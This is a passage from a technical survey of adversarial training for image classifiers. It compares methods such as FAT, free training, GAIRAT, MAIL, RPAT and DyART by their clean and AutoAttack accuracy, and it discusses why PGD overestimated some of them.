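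On CIFAR-10, blind adversarial training reached 85.8% clean accuracy with a small network, compared with 84.0% for PGD training at a budget of 0.024 and 81.3% for training on unmodified DeepFool examples. Under a PGD attack at 0.03, close to 8/255, their accuracies were 46.8%, 46.6% and 50.1%, respectively. These figures are not credible measures of robustness, because the undefended network scored 39.5% under the same attack. Strong attacks normally reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero, so the attack was probably too weak or had poor gradients to follow.

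Even against that attack, the method is weak at larger budgets. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, blind adversarial training kept only 5.8% accuracy, while PGD training for that budget kept 93.8%. Averaging perturbation lengths means the user does not have to choose a budget, but it does not guarantee that the model will withstand an attack of any particular size.

### Early stopping since 2020

FAT, MMA, ATES and blind adversarial training date from 2018 to 2020, and their accuracy figures reflect that period. In 2023, Yang, Kong and Kim described FAT and MMA as modifications of PGD training but left both out of their main comparison. The 2025 and 2026 work on fast adversarial training discussed earlier uses ordinary multi-step PGD, not FAT, as its reference. Early stopping has therefore not replaced the full attack as the standard in those comparisons. ATAS later adjusted the attack to each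 image by changing the step size instead of the stopping place.

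## Training on several points of the same path

FAT and MMA training pick one point for each image. Other methods train on points from successive steps of the attack, add a second point to the loss alongside the endpoint, or use the straight line between the clean image and the endpoint.

### Spreading one attack over many epochs

Intermediate examples are worth training on only if they expose errors that the endpoint would also expose. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019) measured this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense*. They ran the basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) for ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Classifiers with ordinary or FGSM training fell below 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, by about the eighth step. Classifiers trained on iterative attacks kept most of their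 accuracy, and most of the drop they did have occurred by about the sixth step.

The result for the defended classifiers is weaker evidence than it seems, because a steady decline would also put 60% of the loss in the first six steps. A 2020 paper by the same researchers, *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, provides better evidence. It reports the error rate at each step of a 30-step attack as a fraction of the final error rate. The perturbation could reach its limit after ten steps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and after seven on CIFAR-10. At about that point, the fraction for defended classifiers was already near 0.8 on the first two datasets and 0.9 on CIFAR-10.

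So the last 20 steps added fairly few errors. But the ratio also includes images the classifier gets wrong without any attack. A defended CIFAR-10 classifier in the same paper has 80.83% clean accuracy and 46.77% accuracy under attack, so its clean errors alone would give a ratio of about 0.36.

The researchers built a training schedule on these measurements. It spreads one attack over many epochs:

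1. In the first epoch, take one gradient step of size ε/n₁ from each clean image, and train on the clean and perturbed images.
2. Save the perturbed images. In the next epoch, take another step from them, using the updated weights.
3. After n₂ epochs, return to the clean images and start again.

Each epoch needs only one attack gradient per image. Since the weights change between steps, the saved points don't form an attack path against any single model.

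Setting n₂ above n₁ adds epochs with strong examples to the schedule. With n₁ = 10 and n₂ = 20, the perturbation can be at its limit from the tenth epoch to the twentieth. With both set to 10, it can reach the limit only in the last epoch of each cycle.

Liu and colleagues first tested the schedule with n₁ = 10 and n₂ = 20. On Fashion-MNIST, the trained model reached 66.03% accuracy under a 30-step attack, and training took 18.7 seconds per epoch. Training on a full 30-step attack raised accuracy to 70.75% but took 142.4 seconds per epoch. FGSM training reached only 6.18% and took 17.1 seconds. The 2020 paper repeated the comparison with total training times and added CIFAR-10.

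| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under iterative attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One step per epoch | 99.00% | 92.55% | 293 seconds |
| MNIST | Full attack every epoch | 99.01% | 93.83% | 867 seconds |
| Fashion-MNIST | One step per epoch | 88.96% | 65.93% | 391 seconds |
| Fashion-MNIST | Full attack every epoch | 86.19% | 69.71% | 1,159 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | One step per epoch | 77.21% | 43.69% | 7.4 hours |
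| CIFAR-10 | Full attack every epoch | 80.83% | 46.77% | 30.9 hours |

On CIFAR-10, the schedule cut training time by 76% and robust accuracy by about three points. This is only weak evidence about intermediate examples, because with the settings used, n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 10, the perturbation was certain to be below its limit in only one epoch out of ten. The result mainly shows that a perturbation saved from an earlier epoch can partly replace a fresh attack. Neither paper tested its models with AutoAttack, so the loss of robustness may be larger than it appears.

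### Using the gradient from every step

The backward pass that gives PGD its input gradient can also produce the gradient for the weights with little extra computation. PGD training doesn't use the weight gradient until the last step. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, processes each batch m times in a row and uses both gradients each time to update the weights and the perturbation. The perturbation carries over to the next repeat. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of weight updates the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, 80 epochs become 10.

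*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* raises two objections to this method. Repeating one batch may make the network forget what it learned from others. Each step is also as large as the whole budget, so most pixel values jump between their limits and the attack rarely visits points in between.

The paper's own tests support the second objection. After free training with ten repeats on MNIST, the network had 95.94% accuracy under FGSM but 1.56% under the iterative attack. Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar, and the pattern looks like catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10, free training with eight repeats did not collapse, reaching 73.96% clean accuracy and 38.68% under the iterative attack in 7.2 hours. The one-step-per-epoch schedule was about five points more robust after nearly the same training time. That schedule's developers ran the comparison,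 so free training may do better when others run it.

FreeLB adapts the idea to language models. An attack can't change a word slightly, so FreeLB perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. It holds the weights fixed for K attack steps, collects the weight gradient at each one, and then updates the weights once with the average:

θ ← θ − η · (1/K) · Σ ∇_θ ℓ(f(x + δₜ; θ), y), summed over t = 0 to K − 1

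η is the learning rate and δₜ is the perturbation after t steps. All K points lie on one attack path against the same model, whereas free training updates the model after every step. FreeLB lowers the average loss along the path instead of the loss at its worst point. It is meant to improve accuracy on ordinary text, so its success there isn't evidence about robust accuracy.

Some points on the path can influence training much more than others, even when their losses are averaged equally. In the earlier linear example, the factors 1/(1 + e^m), which scale each point's effect on the weights, add up to 4.07 over the first eight points, from the clean input to step 7. The four correctly classified points contribute only 0.19 of this, less than 5%. When a classifier is this confident, averaging over the path trains it mostly on the points beyond the boundary.

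Attack paths have also been used to train models that link images and text. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes an earlier method that fine-tunes CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, and takes the attack's trajectory into account when generating adversarial images.

### Adding the first misclassified point

Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, train on the endpoint of the path and also on the first misclassified point along it. They add this point to recover clean accuracy lost to remedies for robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test data falls as adversarial training continues, while training accuracy still rises.

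In their ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.64% at the best epoch to 45.06% at the last of 200 epochs, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.04% to 42.64%. Clean accuracy rose from 82.03% to 84.37%. The decline in robust accuracy typically starts after the first cut in the learning rate, which here came at epoch 100.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the network memorizes examples with a high loss and becomes too confident about them. Temporal ensembling addresses this by keeping a running average of the network's predictions for each image and penalizing departures from it. Another explanation is that examples whose loss is already low are the cause. Weight perturbation shifts the weights to raise the loss on these examples before computing the update. Hameed and Buesser found that combining the two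 methods brought no clear further gain in robustness, and each method left clean accuracy below the level ordinary adversarial training reached in its last epoch.

#### The objective and its cost

With temporal ensembling, the loss for one image becomes

ℓ(f(x′), y) + w · ‖p(x′) − ẑ(x′)‖₂² + ℓ(f(x̃), y) + w · ‖p(x̃) − ẑ(x)‖₂²

Here x′ is the first misclassified point, x̃ is the endpoint, p is the vector of predicted probabilities and w sets the strength of the penalty. The running averages ẑ weight past predictions by 0.9 and the current prediction by 0.1. Both points keep the original label. When the method also uses weight perturbation, it computes the classification losses with the perturbed weights.

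This definition of x′ doesn't cover images that the model classifies correctly throughout the attack. If the method uses the endpoint as x′ for these images, as FAT does, the endpoint counts twice.

Finding x′ takes only one extra forward pass, because PGD already computes the predictions at earlier steps. Training on x′ adds one forward and one backward pass. A ten-step attack and a weight update normally need 22 passes, so these three extra passes raise the total to about 25, an increase of 14%.

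The linear example shows why the second point might help. At a learning rate of 0.1, training on the endpoint alone reduced the clean input's L∞ margin from 1.714 to 1.701. Training on the sum of both losses gives w = (2.988, 3.8) and b = −4.812, so the margin rises to 11.752/6.788 = 1.731. The margin function at the endpoint improves from −16 to −15.4, as it did without the extra point. This is only an illustration because, as before, the effect on the margin depends on where the origin lies.

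#### Results and the clean-image control

Hameed and Buesser also tried the clean image as the second point. The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over five runs at the best epoch.

| Dataset and remedy, ResNet-18 | No second point | First misclassified point | Clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ensembling | 82.11% / 49.99% | 83.99% / 50.17% | 85.62% / 50.09% |
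| CIFAR-10, ensembling and weight perturbation | 81.06% / 50.67% | 83.71% / 50.38% | 86.17% / 48.13% |
| CIFAR-100, ensembling | 56.43% / 26.19% | 58.78% / 25.99% | 60.71% / 25.72% |
| CIFAR-100, ensembling and weight perturbation | 56.60% / 27.08% | 62.50% / 26.57% | 66.38% / 24.00% |
| SVHN, ensembling | 89.17% / 45.81% | 91.58% / 45.37% | 91.75% / 42.42% |
| SVHN, ensembling and weight perturbation | 91.53% / 51.57% | 92.43% / 51.27% | 93.18% / 48.71% |

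Adding the first misclassified point raised clean accuracy in every case, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Changes in AutoAttack accuracy ranged from −0.5 to +0.2 points. FAT, which replaces the endpoint instead of adding to it, lost about two points. The training settings differ, but keeping the endpoint seems to preserve much more robustness.

The clean-image control makes the role of the boundary less clear. With ensembling alone on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the clean image instead of the boundary point raised clean accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by less than 0.3 points, so there was little reason to look for the boundary. In the other four cases, the boundary point gave two to three points more AutoAttack accuracy than the clean image. This may be because it is near the boundary, or only because it is perturbed and the clean image is not. Testing a point at a fixed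 fraction of the perturbation budget would help separate these explanations.

Adding the boundary point doesn't prevent robust overfitting by itself. On SVHN, the network fits the training images before ensembling begins at epoch 90, and AutoAttack accuracy fell to about 39.5% by the last epoch with or without the boundary point. When weight perturbation was also used, the model trained with the boundary point still had 49.42% accuracy at the last epoch.

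Selecting the best epoch on test data makes the table's figures somewhat optimistic. In the last epoch on CIFAR-100, with both remedies, using the boundary point still raised clean accuracy from 57.44% to 62.45% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 26.58% to 25.74%.

### Helper examples beyond the endpoint

Hameed and Buesser call their boundary points "helper" examples. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's HAT uses the same term for different points, which lie well beyond the endpoint and often have another class's label.

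Hameed and Buesser's points therefore push the boundary outwards, while HAT's keep it from moving too far out. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) supports the reasoning behind HAT, as it reports that adversarial training widens margins too much along adversarial directions. Its method also uses a second network, as a teacher, to keep the boundary at a moderate distance.

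HAT makes small gains over TRADES on CIFAR-10, but its results on CIFAR-100 are less favourable. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists HAT with a ResNet-18 at 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% under AutoAttack, while the paper's own run of TRADES reached 55.39% and 24.51%. HAT's figures come from earlier publications, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

### Interpolating between the clean image and the attack

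Adversarial vertex mixup trains on random points along a straight line. One end is the clean image x, and the other is a "vertex" that extends the attack's perturbation δ by a factor γ:

x_t = x + t · γ · δ, with t drawn at random between 0 and 1

With γ = 2, the line runs from the clean image to a point twice as far away as the endpoint, so the endpoint is at t = 0.5. The label also changes along the line, with the correct class receiving a probability of (1 − t) · λ₁ + t · λ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the probabilities chosen for it at t = 0 and t = 1. The other classes share the rest equally. If λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.5 and there are ten classes, the label at t = 0.5 gives the correct class 75% and each other class about 2.8%.

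The soft label partly addresses the objection that a heavily perturbed image shouldn't keep a fully certain label. But the label depends only on the position along the line, not on where the boundary lies or which other class the image has come to resemble. PGD may also turn on its way to the endpoint, so points on the straight line may not lie on the attack path.

#### Requiring steady changes in the scores

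*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) also uses a point on the straight line but gives it no label. Its method, robust perception adversarial training (RPAT), penalizes scores that change unevenly between the clean image and the endpoint.

Wang and Liu used PGD-20 to attack a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, and measured the mean squared change in the network's scores. The change was smaller for images on which the attack succeeded than for those on which it failed. They found the opposite in a normally trained network tested with random noise. They conclude that adversarial training already makes the network learn the hard examples too thoroughly, leaving it insensitive to perturbations that should help it place the boundary.

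A simpler explanation for the measurement is that the images that fail started with margins closer to zero. If the attack lowers the margin function from 4 to 1 on one image and from 0.5 to −0.5 on another, only the second fails, although its scores change less. Small changes among the failures are therefore consistent with Wang and Liu's more modest conclusion that the boundary lies closer to the images that fail. They don't show that the network has learned these images better, and the experiment doesn't test whether over-learning brought the boundary closer.

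The RPAT loss adds one term to the usual loss on the endpoint. With z for the vector of class scores and x_α = x + α(x̃ − x), it is

ℓ(f(x̃), y) + λ · MSE( (z(x_α) − z(x)) / α , (z(x̃) − z(x_α)) / (1 − α) )

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two vectors, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Wang and Liu set α = 0.5, so the method evaluates the midpoint of the perturbation. The two vectors then differ by four times the gap between the midpoint's scores and the average of the scores at the two ends. If the correct class scores 6 on the clean image and 2 at the endpoint, the penalty is smallest when it scores 4 at the midpoint. The penalty resembles the local linearity penalties used to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

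However, the penalty is also zero if the scores don't change at all. It rewards an even change rather than a larger one, so it doesn't directly correct the excessive consistency that Wang and Liu describe. Its benefit could come from smoother scores even if their account of over-learning is wrong.

They added the penalty to four training methods. One, Consistency-AT, trains the network to give similar predictions on attacked versions of two random augmentations of an image, such as different crops. The table again gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy.

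| Base method, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, without penalty | CIFAR-10, with penalty | CIFAR-100, without penalty | CIFAR-100, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.20% / 48.00% | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.22% / 24.88% |
| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 80.02% / 47.47% | 55.39% / 24.51% | 57.50% / 25.05% |
| MART | 77.93% / 46.70% | 75.44% / 47.03% | 49.83% / 25.00% | 50.72% / 25.34% |
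| Consistency-AT | 83.42% / 47.72% | 84.12% / 48.98% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 60.33% / 26.31% |

Both measures improved in five of the eight comparisons. In the remaining three, one improved and the other fell. The gains in robustness were smaller when Wang and Liu added the penalty to ReBAT, a stronger baseline that averages weights during training and adjusts the balance between the network and the attack. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy rose from 85.25% to 86.76%, but AutoAttack accuracy rose only from 54.78% to 54.97%.

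Unlike FAT's results, these gains mostly persist under AutoAttack. Wang and Liu also tried α = 0.2, α = 0.8 and random values. They chose the midpoint, α = 0.5, to represent a condition that should hold along the whole line, so the gains aren't evidence that the midpoint is special.

#### The 2026 successor

*Robust Alignment*, which has the same lead author as the 2025 study, tests how much the strength of training perturbations matters for images near the boundary. Wang and colleagues define these as correctly classified images that an attack can cause the model to misclassify with a tenth of the usual budget, or 0.8/255. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reduced the perturbation for these images to a tenth of the budget or to zero. Robust accuracy barely changed, and reducing the perturbation to a tenth improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation for the other correctly classified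 images severely damaged robustness.

The two groups probably differ greatly in size. If margins were spread evenly between zero and twice the budget, only 5% of images would count as boundary images. Changing the treatment of so few images should have a small effect whatever their role in training. A fairer test would reduce the perturbation for the same number of images from each group.

Robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT) uses the small perturbation for boundary images, which keeps their training points near the crossing. It also attacks two random augmentations of each image and blends the results. A consistency penalty encourages the network's prediction on this blend to match the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked versions. The theoretical target concerns points partway along a perturbation, as in RPAT, but the penalty doesn't evaluate those points because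 the blend lies between two separate attacked images.

With a ResNet-18, RAAT reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 58.53% and 25.65% on CIFAR-100. The two papers report identical clean and AutoAttack accuracies for their four baselines, which makes the methods easy to compare. On CIFAR-10, RAAT is about level with PGD training plus the RPAT penalty. It scores lower than Consistency-AT plus that penalty on both measures and both datasets, although RAAT also relies on consistency between augmentations.

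Wang and colleagues report a better result after building RAAT into ReBAT. With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this version reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.27% and 50.75% for RPAT. But the 2025 study had reported 82.63% and 51.00% for RPAT with the same architecture. The improvement over those figures is smaller, at 0.13 points of clean accuracy and 0.65 points under AutoAttack.

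Their comparison also omits Hameed and Buesser's method, which adds the first misclassified point to training. Wang and colleagues rank methods by the mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy, and their best result on CIFAR-100 is 42.5%, from RAAT. Hameed and Buesser's method, combined with ensembling and weight perturbation, had already reached 44.5% in 2022 on a similar network. Its clean accuracy is higher than RAAT's (62.50% against 56.92%), but its AutoAttack accuracy is lower (26.57% against 28.08%).

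## Weighting training examples by their distance from the boundary

The methods so far differ in which points of the attack path they train on. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) trains on the endpoint and uses the rest of the path only to estimate how far the image is from the boundary. The fewer steps the attack needs to fool the model on an image, the more that image counts in the loss.

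Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, base the method on a network's limited capacity. A ResNet-18 can fit all its clean CIFAR-10 training images, but after 100 epochs of adversarial training it still misclassified some attacked ones, and larger networks did only slightly better. As training went on, more and more images were classified correctly under attack. Their number jumped after the first cut in the learning rate, which is also when robust overfitting tends to begin. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that these secure images outweigh the few vulnerable ones that could still improve the boundary.

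Cross-entropy already gives misclassified points larger gradients than confidently and correctly classified ones. Some researchers argue that this isn't enough in adversarial training, because a network trained on the highest-loss points learns to avoid high losses, and the loss then separates important images from unimportant ones less clearly.

### Turning a step count into a weight

Let κ be the number of PGD steps needed to fool the model and K the maximum number of steps. The weight is

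ω = (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

where λ shifts the curve and is 0 in the main experiments. With K = 10, an image that fails after one step has 5 · (1 − 0.2) = 4 inside the tanh, so its weight is 0.9997. For an image that survives all ten steps, the value is −5 and the weight is 0.000045.

| Steps to failure, κ | Weight ω |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean image misclassified) | 0.99995 |
| 1 | 0.9997 |
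| 4 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |

GAIRAT then divides each weight by the batch total, so only the ratios matter. About 22,000 surviving images together have the same weight as one that fails after a single step, so in practice GAIRAT stops training on the surviving images. It first weights all images equally for a burn-in period, 60 of the 120 epochs in the main experiment, because an untrained network's boundary is a poor guide to which images will be hard to defend.

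### Gains under PGD, losses under AutoAttack

The original tests used a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10. The last column below gives accuracy under a stronger version of PGD, with five random starts of 40 steps each. GAIR-FAT applies the weights to FAT.

| Training, best checkpoint | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD, 5 × 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
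| FAT | 89.16% | 51.24% | 46.14% |
| GAIRAT | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |
| GAIR-FAT | 88.59% | 56.21% | 53.50% |

GAIRAT gained 5.9 points of accuracy under PGD-20 and lost about one point of clean accuracy. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues added the weights to TRADES, the gain was 6.9 points under PGD-20 but only 2.4 under a stronger PGD attack. They also claim that GAIRAT relieves robust overfitting, but their results support this only under PGD-20. Between the best and last checkpoints, GAIRAT lost 4.1 points under PGD-20 while ordinary training lost 5.2, but under the stronger attack GAIRAT lost 5.3 and ordinary training 5.2.

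Under AutoAttack, the gain became a large deficit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on two networks. Yang, Kong and Kim retrained it on another network, as did Xu, Sun and colleagues.

| Retest on CIFAR-10 | Network | Ordinary training, PGD | Ordinary training, AutoAttack | GAIRAT, PGD | GAIRAT, AutoAttack |
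|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 48.91% | 44.90% | 54.81% | 33.35% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10 | 49.43% | 48.46% | 58.74% | 40.30% |
| Yang, Kong and Kim | WideResNet-34-10 | 57.50% | 53.98% | 67.27% | 46.41% |
| Xu, Sun and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | not given | 53.20% | not given | 38.16% |

GAIRAT was 7.6 to 15 points less robust than ordinary adversarial training. Each of these groups was proposing a competing method, but careless retraining is unlikely to explain the gap, because three of GAIRAT's six authors also co-wrote the paper that the first two rows come from.

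The original paper reports one favourable AutoAttack result. With 500,000 extra images, a version of GAIRAT reached 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for the method it modified. But this version weights the penalty on each image's PGD example by ω and the penalty on a second example, from the Carlini and Wagner attack, by 1 − ω. Secure images therefore keep their full weight, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of reducing it.

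### Why PGD overestimated GAIRAT

Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found the weakness by multiplying the network's scores by a constant before PGD computed its loss. Accuracy fell to 43.89% on a GAIRAT network they had trained. The original paper reports 53.76% under PGD-20 for the last checkpoint, though some of the difference may come from the retraining. Hitaj and colleagues attribute the weakness to the reweighted loss, which biases the network towards some examples and gives it gradients that mislead ordinary PGD, a form of gradient masking.

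Scaling the scores changes only the direction of the attack, not the boundary, so any additional errors were there all along. The gradient of the cross-entropy shows why the direction changes:

∇ₓ ℓ = Σ pⱼ · (∇f_j − ∇f_y), summed over the wrong classes j

PGD therefore moves towards every wrong class at once, weighting each by its probability pⱼ. Suppose the correct class scores 1.0 and two wrong classes score 0.8 and 0.6. The higher-scoring wrong class gets only 55% of the total weight on wrong classes, and the other gets 45%. If all three scores are multiplied by ten, the higher-scoring wrong class gets 88%. GAIRAT does almost nothing to keep the scores of secure images far apart, which may be why its gradients are so mixed.

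The Carlini and Wagner attack focuses on the closest rival class, so it should also work well against GAIRAT. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, GAIRAT's accuracy was 54.81% under 100-step PGD and 39.86% under the Carlini and Wagner attack. Ordinary adversarial training had 48.91% accuracy under PGD and 51.61% under Carlini and Wagner.

In their paper, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues don't respond to Hitaj and colleagues, but they acknowledge that GAIRAT resists PGD better than other attacks. They report that accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack dropped to around 40% for both GAIRAT and ordinary training, and attribute this to a mismatch between that attack and the one used in training. They add that a defence trained on one attack shouldn't be expected to resist all attacks. The ResNet-18 results weaken the mismatch explanation because ordinary training also used PGD and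 had no such drop.

### Why the step count is a poor ruler

Even a correct attack would give GAIRAT a coarse measurement. With ten steps, κ has only eleven possible values, and one step in the middle of the range changes the weight from 0.50 to 0.12. GAIRAT's pseudocode also checks the prediction before each step, so an image first misclassified after the tenth step gets κ = 10, the same as an image that is still classified correctly. Wang, Liu and colleagues found vulnerable images among those with κ = 10.

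Zhang, Zhu and colleagues treat κ times the step size as an approximate distance to the boundary. Their steps are 0.007 long and the budget is 0.031, so an attack that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit on its fifth step. Later steps only move the image around within the budget, so counting them measures how long the attack searched rather than how far it had to travel. The formula would place an image with κ = 10 at 0.07 from the boundary, more than twice as far as the attack can go.

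A random start also changes the number of steps. In the linear example, m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, an attack from (3, 2) with steps of 0.5 needs four steps. Starting at (2.5, 1.5) reduces this to three, and starting at (3.5, 2.5) raises it to five. The same input could therefore have a weight of 0.98, 0.88 or 0.50, although its distance from the boundary is unchanged.

The step count also depends on which attack produces the path. Wang, Liu and colleagues attacked one image with 50 steps of PGD. The loss stopped rising at about the 14th step, and the model still classified the image correctly, so GAIRAT would have treated the image as secure. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size caused a misclassification at about the same step. Durgule's step counts distinguished an undefended model from two defended ones, but ranking individual images for one model requires much more precision.

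### MAIL: a margin from predicted probabilities

Margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), which Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed to fix these problems, replaces the step count with the probabilistic margin:

PM = p_y − max pⱼ, over all classes j other than y

This is the margin function computed from probabilities instead of scores, so it lies between −1 and 1. It can be measured at the clean image or at the endpoint. The endpoint gave slightly better results overall, and the main experiments use it. The weight is

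ω = 1 / (1 + e^(γ · (PM − β)))

where β is the margin at which the weight is one half and γ sets how steeply it falls. MAIL scales the weights in each batch to average 1, and begins using them at the first cut in the learning rate. MAIL-AT applies them to ordinary adversarial training with γ = 10 and β = −0.5. MAIL-TRADES uses γ = 2 and β = 0, and weights only the penalty on differences between clean and attacked predictions, so every clean image keeps its full classification loss.

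| Endpoint probability, correct class and closest rival | PM | MAIL-AT weight | MAIL-TRADES weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.000002 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0009 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

MAIL-AT gives almost no weight to an image whose endpoint lies exactly on the boundary and concentrates its weight on images that the attack drives deep into another class. MAIL-TRADES weights images much more evenly, since its largest possible weight is only about seven times its smallest.

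The milder version did better under AutoAttack. On ResNet-18, MAIL-TRADES scored 50.60% against 48.10% for TRADES, though clean accuracy fell from 84.00% to 81.84%. On WideResNet-32-10 it gained only half a point, 53.90% against 53.40%, with a similar loss of clean accuracy. MAIL-AT matched GAIRAT's high PGD scores and avoided most of its losses, but under AutoAttack it was still less robust than ordinary adversarial training, scoring 44.22% against 44.90% on ResNet-18 and 47.10% against 48.46% on WideResNet-32-10.

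Wang, Liu and colleagues credit the improvement over GAIRAT to a measure that is continuous and doesn't depend on the path, but their experiments give limited support for either explanation. When they replaced the smooth weights in MAIL-TRADES with two values, 0.8 for images below the threshold and 0.2 for those above it, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.30%, almost the same as with smooth weights. Avoiding extreme weights therefore seems to matter more than having many different ones.

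The margin at the endpoint depends on where the attack ends, but not on how it got there. If PGD gets stuck before the boundary, as it did in the 50-step example, PM is positive and MAIL also treats the image as relatively secure. MAIL-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack depended heavily on the attack used in training. It was 44.22% with PGD, 37.20% with the Carlini and Wagner attack and 32.10% with the attack that TRADES uses. Changing the attack changes the training points as well as the weights, so the weights may not account for the whole drop.

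Like the margin function, PM isn't a distance, because it depends on the scale of the scores. Xu, Sun and colleagues make a similar objection. In their retest on a WideResNet-28-10, MAIL-TRADES reached 50.14% under AutoAttack and TRADES reached 54.28%, which reverses the original result.

### DyART: weighting by distance

Xu, Sun and colleagues developed dynamics-aware robust training (DyART) from their formula for the boundary's speed. DyART directly estimates each example's distance from the boundary and trains at the nearest boundary point it can find instead of the endpoint.

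FAB, which they used to measure the boundary's movement, takes too long for training because each iteration needs a separate gradient for every class. DyART therefore smooths the margin function, as MMA training does, but adds an adjustable constant β:

Φ(x) = f_y(x) − (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · f_j(x)), summed over all classes j other than y

The soft boundary is where Φ = 0. An adapted version of FAB searches for the nearest point on it, using 20 iterations per image, and the computation per iteration doesn't grow with the number of classes. On this boundary, the true margin function lies between 0 and ln(K − 1)/β. With ten classes and β = 5, as in the experiments, the upper limit is 0.44. MMA training in effect sets β to 1, which gives a limit of 2.2, so DyART has a tighter limit on how far its training points can be from the true boundary in score. The soft boundary is never farther from the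 image than the true one, so pushing it outward raises a lower bound on the margin.

#### The objective

DyART minimizes the average clean loss plus λ times the average of a cost h(R), where R is the distance to the soft boundary:

h(R) = (1/α) · e^(−αR) if R is less than r₀, and 0 otherwise

Images that lie on the wrong side of the soft boundary have no margin to increase, so they contribute only their clean loss. The gradient of the cost with respect to the network's weights θ is

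∇_θ h(R) = −e^(−αR) · ∇_θ Φ(x̂) / ‖∇ₓ Φ(x̂)‖₁

for an L∞ margin, where x̂ is the nearest point on the soft boundary. The factor e^(−αR) gives smaller margins more influence, and the denominator comes from the formula for the boundary's speed.

The weighting is meant to reduce a conflict in ordinary adversarial training, which moved the boundary towards more than a quarter of the vulnerable images in a batch. A small training step on the loss guarantees only that the weighted sum of the changes in margin is positive, so some margins can still shrink if others grow enough. Giving small margins more weight makes them less likely to shrink. On the network with no robustness, the boundary moved closer to 29.2% of the images with margins below 4/255 under ordinary adversarial training, compared with 15.3% under DyART.

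But the exponential factor contributes little to this weighting at the published settings. For CIFAR-10, α is 3 and r₀ is 16/255. If R uses the same 0-to-1 pixel scale as r₀, the factor is 0.98 for a margin of 2/255 and 0.85 for a margin of 14/255, so the closer example gets only about 15% more weight from this factor. The cut-off at r₀, the denominator and the choice of training points probably matter more.

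#### Results

Xu, Sun and colleagues tested DyART on a WideResNet-28-10 in the same AutoAttack evaluation that showed MMA training's deficit. AWP is the weight perturbation method mentioned earlier as a remedy for robust overfitting.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
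| AWP | 84.27% | 70.82% | 53.92% | 20.40% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96% | 69.11% | 50.14% | 16.98% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

DyART improved robust accuracy over endpoint training by 1.5 points at 8/255 and 4.7 at 16/255, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Its lead over TRADES at 8/255 was only 0.4 points, but its clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, DyART with a ResNet-18 had 49.71% clean accuracy and 18.02% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Endpoint training had 48.09% and 16.46%. MART came closest to DyART's robustness, at 17.79%.

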